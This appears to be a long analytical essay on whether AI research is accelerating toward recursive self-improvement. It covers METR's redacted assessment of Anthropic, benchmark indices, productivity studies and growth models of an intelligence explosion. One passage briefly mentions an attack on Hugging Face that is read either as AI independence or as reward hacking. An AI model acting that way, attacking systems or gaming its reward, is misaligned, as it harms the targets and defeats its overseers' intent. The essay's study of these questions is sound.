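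Before 2024, time horizons roughly tripled every year. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on the series that METR revised in January 2026, puts the newer pace at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every three and a half months, and predicts a slower pace from 2026 or 2027. Much of the recent gain came from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training rewards its successes. While reinforcement learning was a small part of the computing budget, a company could increase it tenfold without spending much more in total, but that is no longer possible once it is a large part.

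METR can't yet tell whether the slowdown has come, because the best models are now too capable for its tasks to measure accurately. In May 2026 it could give only a lower bound of 16 hours for the time horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, and it warned that its current tasks give unreliable results above that length. Adding longer tasks is expensive because each one requires paying skilled people for days or weeks of work.

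The tasks also come almost entirely from software engineering. Fox, in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, acknowledges the complaint that such a narrow range is weak evidence about AI in general, but replies that these might be the most important tasks and that METR has since found exponential growth in other fields. This is a good reply on the question of whether AI can build better AI, since much of that work is writing and fixing code, but the narrow range matters more for claims about the work of doctors or builders.

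### What one score leaves out

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into a single scale. It uses a statistical method from educational testing that gives each AI model an ability score and each benchmark a difficulty score, chosen to best fit all the results. An old model and a new one can be compared even if they share no benchmarks, because models released between them link their results. Like chess ratings, ECI scores are meaningful only relative to one another.

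A single overall score doesn't show how a model's skills vary. Epoch AI reports in *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) that Anthropic's models are better at software engineering and worse at mathematics than expected from their general scores, although the gap in mathematics may be narrowing. A company that concentrates on coding can therefore be further ahead in the skills that speed up AI research than one would expect from its overall score.

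Epoch AI checked four measures of AI ability for a change of pace and found an acceleration in three. The acceleration coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. People devised the training method for these models, so AI progress can speed up without AI causing it. Since then, the pace has looked fairly steady to outside observers. In Epoch AI's figures to 1 September 2026, the best score rose by about 14 points a year over the previous two years.

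ARC-AGI-3 tests whether an AI can handle unfamiliar tasks. The ARC Prize Foundation puts the AI into game-like environments with no instructions or stated goal, and it has to work out what to do by trial and error. In March 2026 the best model scored less than 1%. In July, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% and solved five tasks that every earlier model had failed, The Decoder reported.

On 3 September the foundation published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%. They differ because of the harness, the software that shows the model the game and passes its moves back. For the lower score, the foundation used the same harness as for other companies' models, so this is the score to compare with Opus 5's 30.2%. For the higher one, it used a harness with features OpenAI had designed to manage which information the model has available during a long game. The higher score is also informative,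 because a company using Astra will give it the best software available. But a player finds out sooner or later whether a move in a game worked, and getting that kind of feedback in a research project may take months.

Mathematical proofs are also easier to check than most research. On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from the unreleased model behind its Navier–Stokes claim. Many include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, so a mathematician only has to confirm that the formal statement matches the intended theorem. OpenAI warned that the results without such proofs could contain errors. Specialists will need a long time to read all the manuscripts, and longer to decide how many are important. The manuscripts are good evidence that AI can do original reasoning at scale, but not that it can choose experiments well.

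### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

Public scores don't cover unreleased models, which companies use in their own research. The best outside evidence on these models is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR put the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff on the work from 12 August to 29 October. METR took no payment, although Anthropic supplied free use of its models for the analysis.

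The investigators interviewed about fifteen employees. They also examined benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of the computing power used for training, estimates of how much training methods had improved, staff numbers, surveys and counts of code. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the models included three that Anthropic had finished training between July and October.

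METR's main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. METR estimates that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). If the earlier rate was about 14 points a year, as in a trend line Anthropic had fitted to its models by the spring of 2026, the new rate is about 26. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes a plainer comparison from METR, that Anthropic seems to have made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years before it.

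Several ranges for the result are in circulation, and they describe different things.

| Multiple of the earlier rate | What it describes |
|---|---|
| About 2; METR would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3 | METR's overall judgement of Anthropic's pace in October 2026 |
| 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) | Growth in Anthropic's benchmark scores since October 2025, with its confidence interval |
| 1.1 to 2.9 | The same growth under other reasonable choices of data and method |
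| 1.4 | The estimate when METR includes models from all developers |

The blogger thezvi calls 1.3 to 3 a confidence interval in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, but the METR summary he quotes says only that the true figure might be closer to either number. The 1.5 to 2.8 interval is narrower because it allows only for statistical error in one calculation. The overall judgement of 1.3 to 3 also has to allow for the chance that the calculation measures the wrong thing.

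Newspaper headlines also left out that METR's estimate applies to well-specified tasks, which a program or a language model can grade. According to Chan and Huamani in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR told readers that its estimate could overstate the acceleration if progress on "messy" tasks has been slower. Anthropic may also have understated its earlier progress, which would make its recent progress look faster. The lower figure of 1.4 for all developers fits that explanation. METR offers another explanation, that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

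METR could instead have underestimated the acceleration. uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German version of METR's summary, lists reasons why this might be so, including that some growth rates have risen further in recent months and that AECI has at times grown more slowly than the models' real-world effects.

The result surprised METR's investigators. They had not expected a large acceleration, because discoveries tend to get harder to make and AI progress depends heavily on growing amounts of compute. Thezvi recalls that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. The result deserves more weight because well-informed people thought it unlikely, although thezvi had expected something like it.

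### What Anthropic held back

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's report, and removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR had submitted about 100 pages. The removed material includes estimates of how quickly training methods are improving and details of what might slow further progress. METR acknowledged that the public must therefore rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

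Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed that the cuts make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that the information is commercially sensitive and that describing what drives the speed-up might provide "a roadmap for others to go faster." Both reasons are plausible, but they don't help outsiders judge whether METR interpreted the hidden evidence correctly. METR itself said that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

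Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public that month, and investors might welcome news of rapid progress. METR had reasons to be careful too, since a company that dislikes its criticism can refuse it access next time. One member of its team discussed a job with Anthropic during the period and turned down an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between making models more capable and making them safe.

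Still, METR made its own assessment. It read both the public version of Anthropic's August risk report and a longer private one, and concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring" (quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*). In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa (2026), *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the private version gave a central estimate of just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

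Anthropic had set an early-warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

The estimates are closer together than the argument over them suggests. According to thezvi, Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the technical document released with the model in September. Another system card implied about 1.7, and the newest internal models raised this to about 1.9. Given METR's wide interval, these estimates don't contradict one another. The difference between 1.8 and 2.1 matters to a company that sets a limit at exactly two, but either would mean that Anthropic's models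 are improving much faster than they were in 2024. McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions match his own, and promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks.

### Ruling out more chips

Faster progress does not by itself show that AI is responsible, because companies have also been spending far more on chips, and bigger training runs produce better models. METR, which had Anthropic's figures for training compute, was confident that faster growth in compute did not cause the acceleration. Growth in compute still accounts for part of the progress, but compute was already growing before October 2025, so that growth doesn't explain why progress sped up afterwards.

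This finding helps with an older disagreement about Claude Mythos Preview. By Anthropic's calculation, Mythos scored 5.8 points above the trend of the company's earlier models, or about five months of progress at the old rate. Claude Opus 4.7, which came out later but was less capable, was only about one point above the same trend. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd considered several explanations for the jump. Mythos cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, so it was probably a much larger model. Building a larger model early can bring progress forward, but the company may not be able to keep up the new pace. Another possibility, which Todd thought unlikely at the time, was that AI had made Anthropic's researchers productive enough to progress three times as fast.

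The newer internal models make it less convincing that a single early jump explains the whole record. Thezvi notes that the released models alone could still be described as one step up at Mythos with an otherwise unchanged rate, but that the unreleased models don't fit that description. The steady 14 points a year in Epoch AI's public figures is therefore compatible with METR's finding. If the acceleration is real, it should also show up in the public index as Anthropic releases those models or their successors.

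METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. On a simple reading, without AI's help Anthropic would now be improving its models at about 1.2 times the earlier rate instead of 1.9 times. METR calls the guess substantially uncertain and thinks other causes probably played a large part in the first speed-up in late 2025. The guess rests partly on evidence outsiders can't see and partly on what staff report about their own work, which is weak evidence.

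### How far to trust people who feel faster

METR itself showed that people can badly misjudge how much AI speeds up their work. According to Second Thoughts' *Not So Fast*, in early 2025 it recruited 16 experienced programmers who worked on large open-source projects. They chose 246 tasks from their own to-do lists and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. METR then randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for, and the programmers recorded their screens as they worked.

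In one small trial, programmers who already knew their code very well took 19% longer when they could use AI, but afterwards they believed it had made them about 20% more productive. A job that would have taken an hour without AI took about 71 minutes with it and felt like 50. The trial showed that even experts can't reliably tell whether AI is speeding them up or slowing them down. It was too small and too narrow to show that AI slows programmers in general.

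The tools have improved a lot since then. In February, METR (2026) reported that follow-up data suggested that newer models do make programmers faster. But METR could no longer run the trial properly, because some programmers refused to take part if they might have to work without AI, and others withheld tasks they did not want to do without it. If the people and tasks that benefit most from AI stay out of a trial, the measured benefit will be too small. Bowley (2026), in *METR’s developer productivity research*, complains that people now quote the follow-up as proof of an 18% gain, although METR considered the data too compromised to support a reliable number.

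Anthropic's staff report much larger gains. In interviews and informal Slack polls, users of its best internal model estimated that they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express. That was twice the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. If researchers were 12 times as productive in everything they do, it would be strange for the company's models to improve only twice as fast. The gap is probably there both because the staff overestimate the benefit, as the programmers did in 2025, and because much of the work has to wait for something that AI doesn't speed up as much, such as chips to run experiments on.

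METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic for relying on such answers. Its review of Anthropic's February risk report found that a staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, because of the small sample, the coarse questions and the way Anthropic had framed them. METR later concluded that interviews and surveys are consistent with a doubling, but this is only modest support for one, because survey answers that run as high as 12 times are consistent with many other figures too.

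Code output can be measured directly. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in the second quarter of 2026 a typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day into the company's software as in 2024. The amount had barely changed from 2021 to 2024. It began to rise in 2025, when Claude became able to run code instead of only suggesting it, and rose faster in 2026 as models began to work alone for longer. Anthropic warns that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because more code is not necessarily better code.

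Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that we can learn something about research by counting code. He calculates that if each new line is worth as much as an old one, standard economic models all imply that coding agents alone have more than doubled what a researcher at Anthropic gets done.

A simple version of such a model shows why the answer depends on the assumptions. Suppose output is proportional to the amount of code raised to the power s, where s is the importance of code in the work. If s is one third, eight times as much code gives 8^(1/3), or twice the output. If s is one half, it gives about 2.8 times the output. But if each line is worth only half as much as before, the useful amount of code grows only fourfold, and with s at one third, output rises to about 1.6 times its earlier level. Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree with his conclusion, and he notes that Claude checked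 the mathematics but no second person did. Even if he is right, doubling each researcher's output would not necessarily double the speed of progress, because researchers share a limited supply of chips.

### Who decides what to try

At Anthropic, AI is speeding up research mostly by assisting people. METR found that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, though researchers described "signs of life" suggesting that it might soon.

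Anthropic makes a similar distinction in *When AI builds itself*. Claude can already carry out a well-specified experiment as well as skilled people or better, and it can often find a method for an unclear engineering problem. It is much weaker at deciding which goals are worth pursuing, and Anthropic describes this weakness as the gap between present AI and a system that could design its own successor.

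*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, published in July 2026 by Peter Kirgis and colleagues, reports two case studies done outside the AI companies. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 were given the questions behind unpublished research papers. They did all the engineering themselves, but the researchers who had written the papers rejected both results. A repeat of one study with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ended in much the same way. Two cases are a small sample, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models. Still, the result matches what Anthropic and METR report, that the models do the work well once somebody has decided what the work should be.

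In September Anthropic began publishing an index of how much of its AI research Claude "leads". The share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Claude still works under human supervision when it leads, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. In a post that thezvi quotes, Todd extrapolates from the index that Claude will lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year.

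The share has risen strikingly fast, but it can't keep multiplying because it can't exceed 100%. Companies also hand over the easiest work first. If what remains is mostly choosing goals, where Claude is weakest, the last quarter could take much longer than the first. The index also measures only who does the work, so a company could hand over half of its research without speeding it up, if the AI worked at the same pace as the people it replaced.

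On Barrat's reading, the attack on Hugging Face would be a sign of the same independence. Ó hÉigeartaigh's explanation amounts to reward hacking, in which a system pursues a high score in a way its makers did not intend.

### A doubled speed and a rising speed

Good's intelligence explosion requires progress to keep accelerating, as each generation of machines speeds up the development of the next. METR has found that Anthropic's pace of progress rose, but that could have been a one-time increase.

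Suppose a company's models gain 14 points in the first year. The table shows the total gain by the end of each year if the pace never changes, if it doubles once, and if it doubles every year.

| End of year | Pace never changes | Pace doubles once | Pace doubles every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| 2 | 28 | 42 | 42 |
| 3 | 42 | 70 | 98 |
| 4 | 56 | 98 | 210 |

At the end of the second year, the last two columns are identical. Anthropic is roughly at that point. METR compared the period since October 2025 with the period before it, which can show that the pace changed once but not whether it is still changing. Splitting the past year in half would leave only a few models in each half and make the estimate even less certain.

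We should expect a useful tool to double the pace of progress once. If Claude saves researchers half their time and next year's model saves them no more than that, progress stays at twice the old speed. For the pace to keep rising, each new model has to help noticeably more than the last, by enough to outweigh any increase in the difficulty of further discoveries. The doubling in self-reported productivity since Mythos 5 would fit this pattern, but it comes from the same kind of polls that METR criticised. METR's remark that some growth rates have risen further in recent months is better evidence, though outsiders can't see most of the data behind it.

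In a September essay, *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?*, the writer Ramez Naam accepted that AI had become much more capable but argued that the rate of improvement had not kept climbing. One of his examples was a set of real research tasks from OpenAI on which newer models had hardly improved. METR's study, published two months later, weakens part of his case because the rate clearly seems to have risen at one company. It doesn't refute the rest, since nobody has shown that the rate is still rising.

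METR's comparison is more persuasive evidence of acceleration than a steep curve of time horizons, since any exponential looks steep on an ordinary graph. AECI rose in a fairly straight line before October 2025, then in a steeper one on the same scale. But a one-point gain near the top of the index may not represent the same improvement as one lower down, and METR notes that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly close to saturation.

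Thezvi concludes that "a naive extrapolation" puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. The extrapolation is naive because it assumes the continuing rise that METR could not establish. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress over the next twelve months, but it changed its view of the possible bottlenecks several times during the study and was not confident in its final view.

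An open-minded reader should still give the study more weight than any robot or brain map. It directly tests the mechanism Good proposed, it was carried out by outsiders, and its result was larger than several of the people best placed to judge had expected. Someone might have given such a doubling by late 2026 a 60% chance if Good's explosion will begin by 2036 and a 20% chance if it won't. The likelihood ratio is then 3, which would raise a 20% estimate that the explosion will begin by 2036 to about 43%. A reader who trusts METR's judgement less because of the redactions should use a smaller ratio.

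The next year of data will be more informative than the last. If Anthropic's models gain about 26 points again between October 2026 and October 2027, the pace will have doubled once and then held steady. A gain of 40 or 50 points, without faster growth in training compute, would mean that the pace was still increasing.

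## Would faster AI research keep accelerating or slow down?

METR found that Anthropic's models now improve about twice as fast as before, but that pace could still rise or fall. Better AI speeds up AI research by adding to the effort that goes into it, while progress also gets harder because researchers make the easier discoveries first. Good's intelligence explosion can happen only if the speedup outweighs the growing difficulty once machines do most of the research.

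### Good's argument in steps

In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers turned Good's few sentences into premises and a conclusion. Slightly simplified, they are:

1. People will build a machine at least as intelligent as a human.
2. If they do, a machine more intelligent than any human will follow soon afterwards.
3. If that happens, a superintelligence will follow soon afterwards, as far above the cleverest human as that human is above a mouse.
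4. Therefore, there will be a superintelligence.

Chalmers allowed for what he called defeaters, such as a war or a decision to stop. He also accepted that the first step could take centuries, so his argument is about whether a singularity will come, not whether it is near.

The argument depends most on the third premise. To support it, Chalmers assumed that a gain in intelligence brings at least a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent machines. If each generation of machines is 10% more capable than the last, capability grows nearly 14,000-fold in a hundred generations. But if the gain starts at 10% and halves with each generation, the total gain never exceeds about 21%. For growth to continue at the initial rate, each gain must make the next one at least as easy.

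Chalmers thought gains would grow rather than shrink. In his view, the difference in ability between Alan Turing and an average person was fairly small, but Turing helped to invent the computer. The philosopher David Thorstad, who disputes the whole argument in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), objects that an observation like this can't support a claim about many generations of machines. He is right, because Turing's example shows at most that one step up in ability had a large effect.

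*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows that an intelligence explosion might not happen even if machines do all of the research. Good had written that one would "unquestionably" follow once a machine could design better machines.

### A model with two outcomes

Economists who study the question mostly use a model that Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain technical progress in whole economies. Applied to AI, it gives the growth rate of software quality as

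A′/A = c · L^a · A^(−b).

A is software quality, for example how much an AI system gets done with a given amount of computing. A′ is how fast A is rising, L is research effort and c is a constant. The number a measures how much extra effort helps. If a is 0.6, ten times as many researchers make progress about four times as fast, because some duplicate each other's work. The number b measures how quickly discoveries get harder. If b is 0.5, software that is four times as good improves at half the rate for the same effort.

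While people do the research, L grows only as fast as companies can hire. Suppose instead that AI does all of it on a fixed stock of chips. Software that is twice as efficient lets those chips run twice as many AI researchers, so L rises in proportion to A and the equation becomes

A′/A = k · A^(a−b),

where k is another constant. Progress speeds up if a is greater than b and slows down if it is smaller. With a at 0.6 and b at 0.5, each doubling of quality takes about 7% less time than the last. The times add up to about 15 times the length of the first doubling, at which point the formula becomes infinite. With b at 0.75, each doubling takes about 11% longer than the last, and the formula never becomes infinite. The table gives the total time in units of the first doubling time.

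| Doublings of quality | b = 0.5 | b = 0.6 | b = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 7.5 | 10 | 17 |
| 20 | 11 | 20 | 64 |
| 30 | 13 | 30 | 197 |
| No limit | 15 | Never | Never |

Researchers usually report the ratio a/b, written r. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if it is below 1. The value of r is 1.2 in the second column of the table and 0.8 in the last.

Even if the acceleration eventually faded, AI research could speed up sharply at first. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, September 2026) estimates how many automated researchers one company could run. OpenAI can generate about 10^13 tokens a day (tokens are the word fragments that language models write), and a day of a human researcher's work corresponds to about 500,000 tokens. That is equivalent to 20 million researchers, or between 2 million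 and 200 million if the 500,000 figure is off by a factor of ten. The leading companies employ thousands of people to do this work.

If automation multiplies research effort by a thousand and a is 0.6, progress immediately becomes about 63 times as fast. With b at 0.75, progress then slows, but so gradually that software would have to improve a trillionfold before the pace fell back to its starting point. This result is not credible, and it follows from the model's assumption that a huge workforce can do useful research immediately, without waiting for chips or for experiments to finish.

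### Falling research productivity

There is plenty of evidence that discoveries get harder. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues divided the rate of progress in several fields by the research effort behind it. They found that doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Across the American economy, progress per researcher had halved about every 13 years.

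Research productivity can fall for decades in a field where r is well above 1, so this decline does not rule out an intelligence explosion. The chip industry went through about 21 doublings while its research effort grew 18-fold, so each doubling needed only about 15% more effort than the one before. If every doubling had also made the researchers 15% more productive, the pace could have held steady with no new hiring. With a set to 1, r is about 5 for chips but, by the same method, only about a third for the American economy as a whole. Chan and colleagues point out that Bloom's team measured spending on equipment as well as people, so the ratio for researchers alone would be lower.

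*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, Epoch AI, 2025) estimates r for AI software by comparing the growth of published research with improvements in computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. The central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9. The 90% range for language models is 1.07 to 3.21, but the ranges for the other two fields extend well below 1.

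Chan and colleagues took average values of 1.40 for a and 1.01 for b from the same work. They assumed that software efficiency now doubles every four and a half months and that nothing else holds research back. Each doubling would then take 76% as long as the last, and after about a year and a half progress would be ten times as fast as it is today.

The paper has attracted attention partly because its authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, along with Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Clark of Anthropic. They call the evidence preliminary and list many reasons why r might be wrong. The average of 1.40 for a deserves more suspicion than it gets. It means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of progress, although people working at the same time usually duplicate some of each other's work. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence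 Explosions*, gives 1 as the usual upper limit. If a is 1 and b is lowered to keep r the same, the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months instead of 17. With the more cautious 0.6 and 0.5 from the table, it takes about five years.

The data behind r are also poor. Ho and Whitfill measured the effort behind language models by counting papers on language processing, but important ideas came from other fields. Residual connections, which help engineers train networks with many layers, came from computer vision. As a check, Ho and Whitfill tried a second method, using OpenAI's staff numbers and spending on computing. Those figures give an r of about 0.96, just below the threshold of 1, while the first method put r above it.

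Both methods also cover years when the companies were buying far more chips. If growth in computing power made some of the discoveries possible, crediting them to researchers overestimates r. Most estimates also leave out improvements that companies make to a model after its main training, which pushes r too low. They also treat better AI as adding more researchers without making any of them cleverer, which Ord calls a "labour explosion". A million mediocre researchers might never find what one brilliant researcher would, so these estimates could understate what better AI adds.

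### Would AI researchers run out of chips?

Researchers test most ideas in AI by training a model and measuring how well it performs. In 2024, only about 10% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development went into the final training of models it released, according to an Epoch AI estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. Most of the rest went to experiments. A company that suddenly gained twenty million AI researchers would still have the same number of chips, so most of those researchers might have to wait to run their experiments.

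Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show that an explosion requires that self-improvement outpace the growing difficulty of discovery and that extra thinking be able to make up for a shortage of chips. Researchers might compensate for scarce chips, for example, by planning experiments more carefully or spotting bad ideas without testing them.

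Ho and Whitfill worked out an intermediate case. They estimated that about two thirds of research spending goes on computing, and assumed that research effort is L^(1/3) × K^(2/3), where L is the number of AI researchers and K is the computing available for experiments. With K fixed, doubling the effort takes eight times as many AI researchers. This cuts r to a third, from 1.2–1.9 to 0.4–0.63, and the acceleration fades. If additional research labor can't substitute for chips at all beyond some point, the supply of chips limits progress whatever the value of r.

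The shortage would be less severe if experiments could stay the same size, because more efficient software would let the same chips run more of them. But if researchers can trust only experiments that are nearly as large as the biggest training runs, the experiments have to grow with those runs. Based on their limited data, Whitfill and Wu found that an explosion through software alone would be impossible in that case, but they could not establish whether experiments need to be that large. Engineers already predict how large models will perform from much smaller ones, which suggests that experiments don't have to grow in step, but some ideas that work in small models fail in large ones.

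Hans Gundlach and colleagues found in 2025 that better algorithms had cut the computing needed to train the largest models by a factor of about 2.5 a year, compared with about 1.5 for small models. Much of the progress therefore seems to have helped only companies that were also buying more chips. Machines that invented better algorithms but had a fixed stock of chips might gain little from them. Cunningham and colleagues offer another explanation, that researchers looked for algorithms suited to large models because their companies kept buying chips. Without new chips, they might have looked for different algorithms.

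A company could test how much computing power affects research progress by giving its teams random amounts of it and comparing what they achieve. It could also ask managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the staff, twice the chips, or both, which would be cheaper but less reliable.

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* takes a position between the sceptics and those who expect extremely rapid, sustained growth. The researchers expect progress to accelerate significantly further at about the time AI surpasses the best humans across science and engineering. They admit that their results depend heavily on guesswork and subjective judgement.

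### How strong the loop is now

AI doesn't yet do all AI research, so Cunningham and colleagues asked whether current AI helps enough for progress to keep accelerating without more staff or chips. They multiplied three quantities to find out.

The return to research is r again, and they set it at about 1 because the efficiency of algorithms and the inputs to research had both been growing about threefold a year. From the Epoch index of AI ability, they estimated that a model gains about 6.5 points when its algorithms become 2.7 times as efficient. Nobody has measured the third quantity, how much each extra point adds to research effort. The product of the three exceeds 1 if each point adds more than 1/6.5, or about 15%. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so the condition would hold at Anthropic if switching from Opus 4.7 to 4.8 had raised research output by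 more than about 15%.

For comparison, they used a survey in which Anthropic's staff said Claude Mythos Preview made them four times as productive. Models had gained 16 points since February 2025, when AI's benefit to programmers was uncertain, so this is a productivity gain of about 9% per point. The true figure is probably lower, since staff probably overestimate the benefit. On this calculation, the acceleration is not yet self-sustaining.

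The result depends heavily on r. If r were 1.5, in the middle of Ho and Whitfill's range, the threshold would fall from 15% to about 10%. At 1.9 it would be about 8%, so a gain of 9% would already exceed it. In a METR note (2026), two of the researchers who wrote the paper call their numbers "very loose" and say they can't rule out a substantial acceleration.

The loop also seems to be getting stronger. Replacing GPT-4 with GPT-5 helped researchers far more than replacing GPT-1 with GPT-2, which didn't help them. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing devoted to running coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months. It probably wouldn't move that much computing away from experiments unless it thought the models were worth it. To reach the 15% threshold, research output would have to double about every five points on the index. At the 26 points a year implied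 by METR's study of Anthropic, that means doubling about every ten weeks.

A loop can double the pace of progress without being self-sustaining, so the calculation doesn't contradict METR's study. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses the same threshold as Yudkowsky's chain reaction, in which each improvement must lead to more than one other. In its model, progress can be fast below the threshold, and a company can cross it before anyone notices an acceleration.

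One reason to doubt that AI research would keep accelerating is that AI may be making only the easy discoveries. In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) compare an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples but reaches only the low branches. The robot speeds up the harvest until those branches are bare. Similarly, if a training run has two equally expensive stages and AI can improve only the second, even making that stage free would only halve the cost of the run. Progress would speed up for a while and then stall, unless AI learned to improve the first stage too.

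### Objections that would rule out an explosion

In *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011), the Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves argued that a "complexity brake" slows science, because the more deeply scientists understand a natural system, the more specialised knowledge and the more elaborate theories they need to go further. Allen and Greaves thought that human-level software would require a deep understanding of the human mind, and that the brake made this very unlikely by 2045.

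Kurzweil replied the same month, arguing that the brain's design can't be impossibly complex because the human genome takes up only about 50 million bytes when compressed. He also cited a planning problem that computers solved 43 million times as fast in 2003 as in 1988. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000, and better algorithms for the remaining factor of 43,000.

The genome argument is weak because a short set of instructions can produce something very hard to understand. Neuroscientists still can't explain a worm with 302 neurons. His example from software is better, although one problem can't represent a whole field. Engineers have since built language models without understanding the mind, which neither side foresaw, so the brake that Allen and Greaves described in neuroscience matters little to AI. The general idea of a brake is still represented by the number b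 in the growth model. It rules out an explosion if b is greater than a, and otherwise only slows one down.

*The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2017), by the AI researcher Toby Walsh, collects six objections. One is that speed is not intelligence, since a dog that thought much faster would still be unlikely to play chess. This is a good argument against the view that faster chips would be enough for a singularity. It doesn't apply to systems that already write research code and prove theorems, because running them faster does produce more research.

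Walsh also argued that being good at a task differs from being good at improving one's ability to do it. People have long been intelligent without learning to improve their own brains much. If the same were true of machines, the third premise of Good's argument would fail. But engineers can edit AI software and test a thousand variants of it, which people can't do with their brains. AI systems already help with that work, even if they still choose research goals badly.

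Walsh's remaining points are less damaging. Human intelligence may not be a special threshold for self-improvement, as he says, but then self-improvement could start below human level as easily as above it. He also notes that for some problems, the work grows so quickly with the size of the problem that faster machines barely help. If each extra item in a puzzle doubles the work, a computer a thousand times as fast can handle only about ten more items. But engineers rarely need the perfect solution to such a problem, and a new AI design only has to improve on the last one.

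François Chollet, who later created the ARC-AGI tests, made a more ambitious case in *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017), where he argued that intelligence depends on its surroundings. Most of what a clever person can do, he said, comes from language, books, tools and other people, and no single brain has ever designed a mind greater than itself. He concluded that a lone machine could not set off an explosion by improving its own brain, because such advances come from civilisation as a whole. He added that science already improves itself by producing better instruments and methods, yet it progresses at a roughly steady pace even as the number of scientists grows enormously.

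Chollet's first point was a fair criticism of stories about one program that rewrites itself in isolation. It applies little to a company that runs millions of copies with internet access and an existing research programme, because those copies would have much of what civilisation supplies. His point about science is stronger, and it agrees with the findings of Bloom and colleagues. But a more efficient AI system adds AI researchers, whereas a discovery in physics doesn't quickly add physicists. Science could therefore progress steadily with people doing the work and still accelerate with machines doing it.

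Thorstad argues that sustained, accelerating growth is an extraordinary claim, and that its supporters need much better evidence than they have given. Processes that seem to accelerate usually stop doing so early, as the world's population did. This is a good reason to distrust a forecast of intelligence rising without limit, but a weaker objection to the calculation by Chan and colleagues, in which progress becomes ten times as fast after software has improved about 360-fold. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the computing needed to match GPT-2 fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. By that measure, software has already improved more than the calculation requires, though the calculation requires the improvement in much less time.

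Thorstad also points to chess and other fields where exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in performance. If intelligence behaves the same way, exponential progress in software might bring only linear gains in intelligence. But whether gains look linear depends on the scale used to measure them. Every 400 points in chess rating multiply a player's odds against a given opponent by ten, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds. An intelligence explosion depends on how much research each extra point of intelligence makes possible. The threshold that Cunningham and colleagues calculated already takes this into account, and changing the scale doesn't change the result.

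### Objections that would delay or limit it

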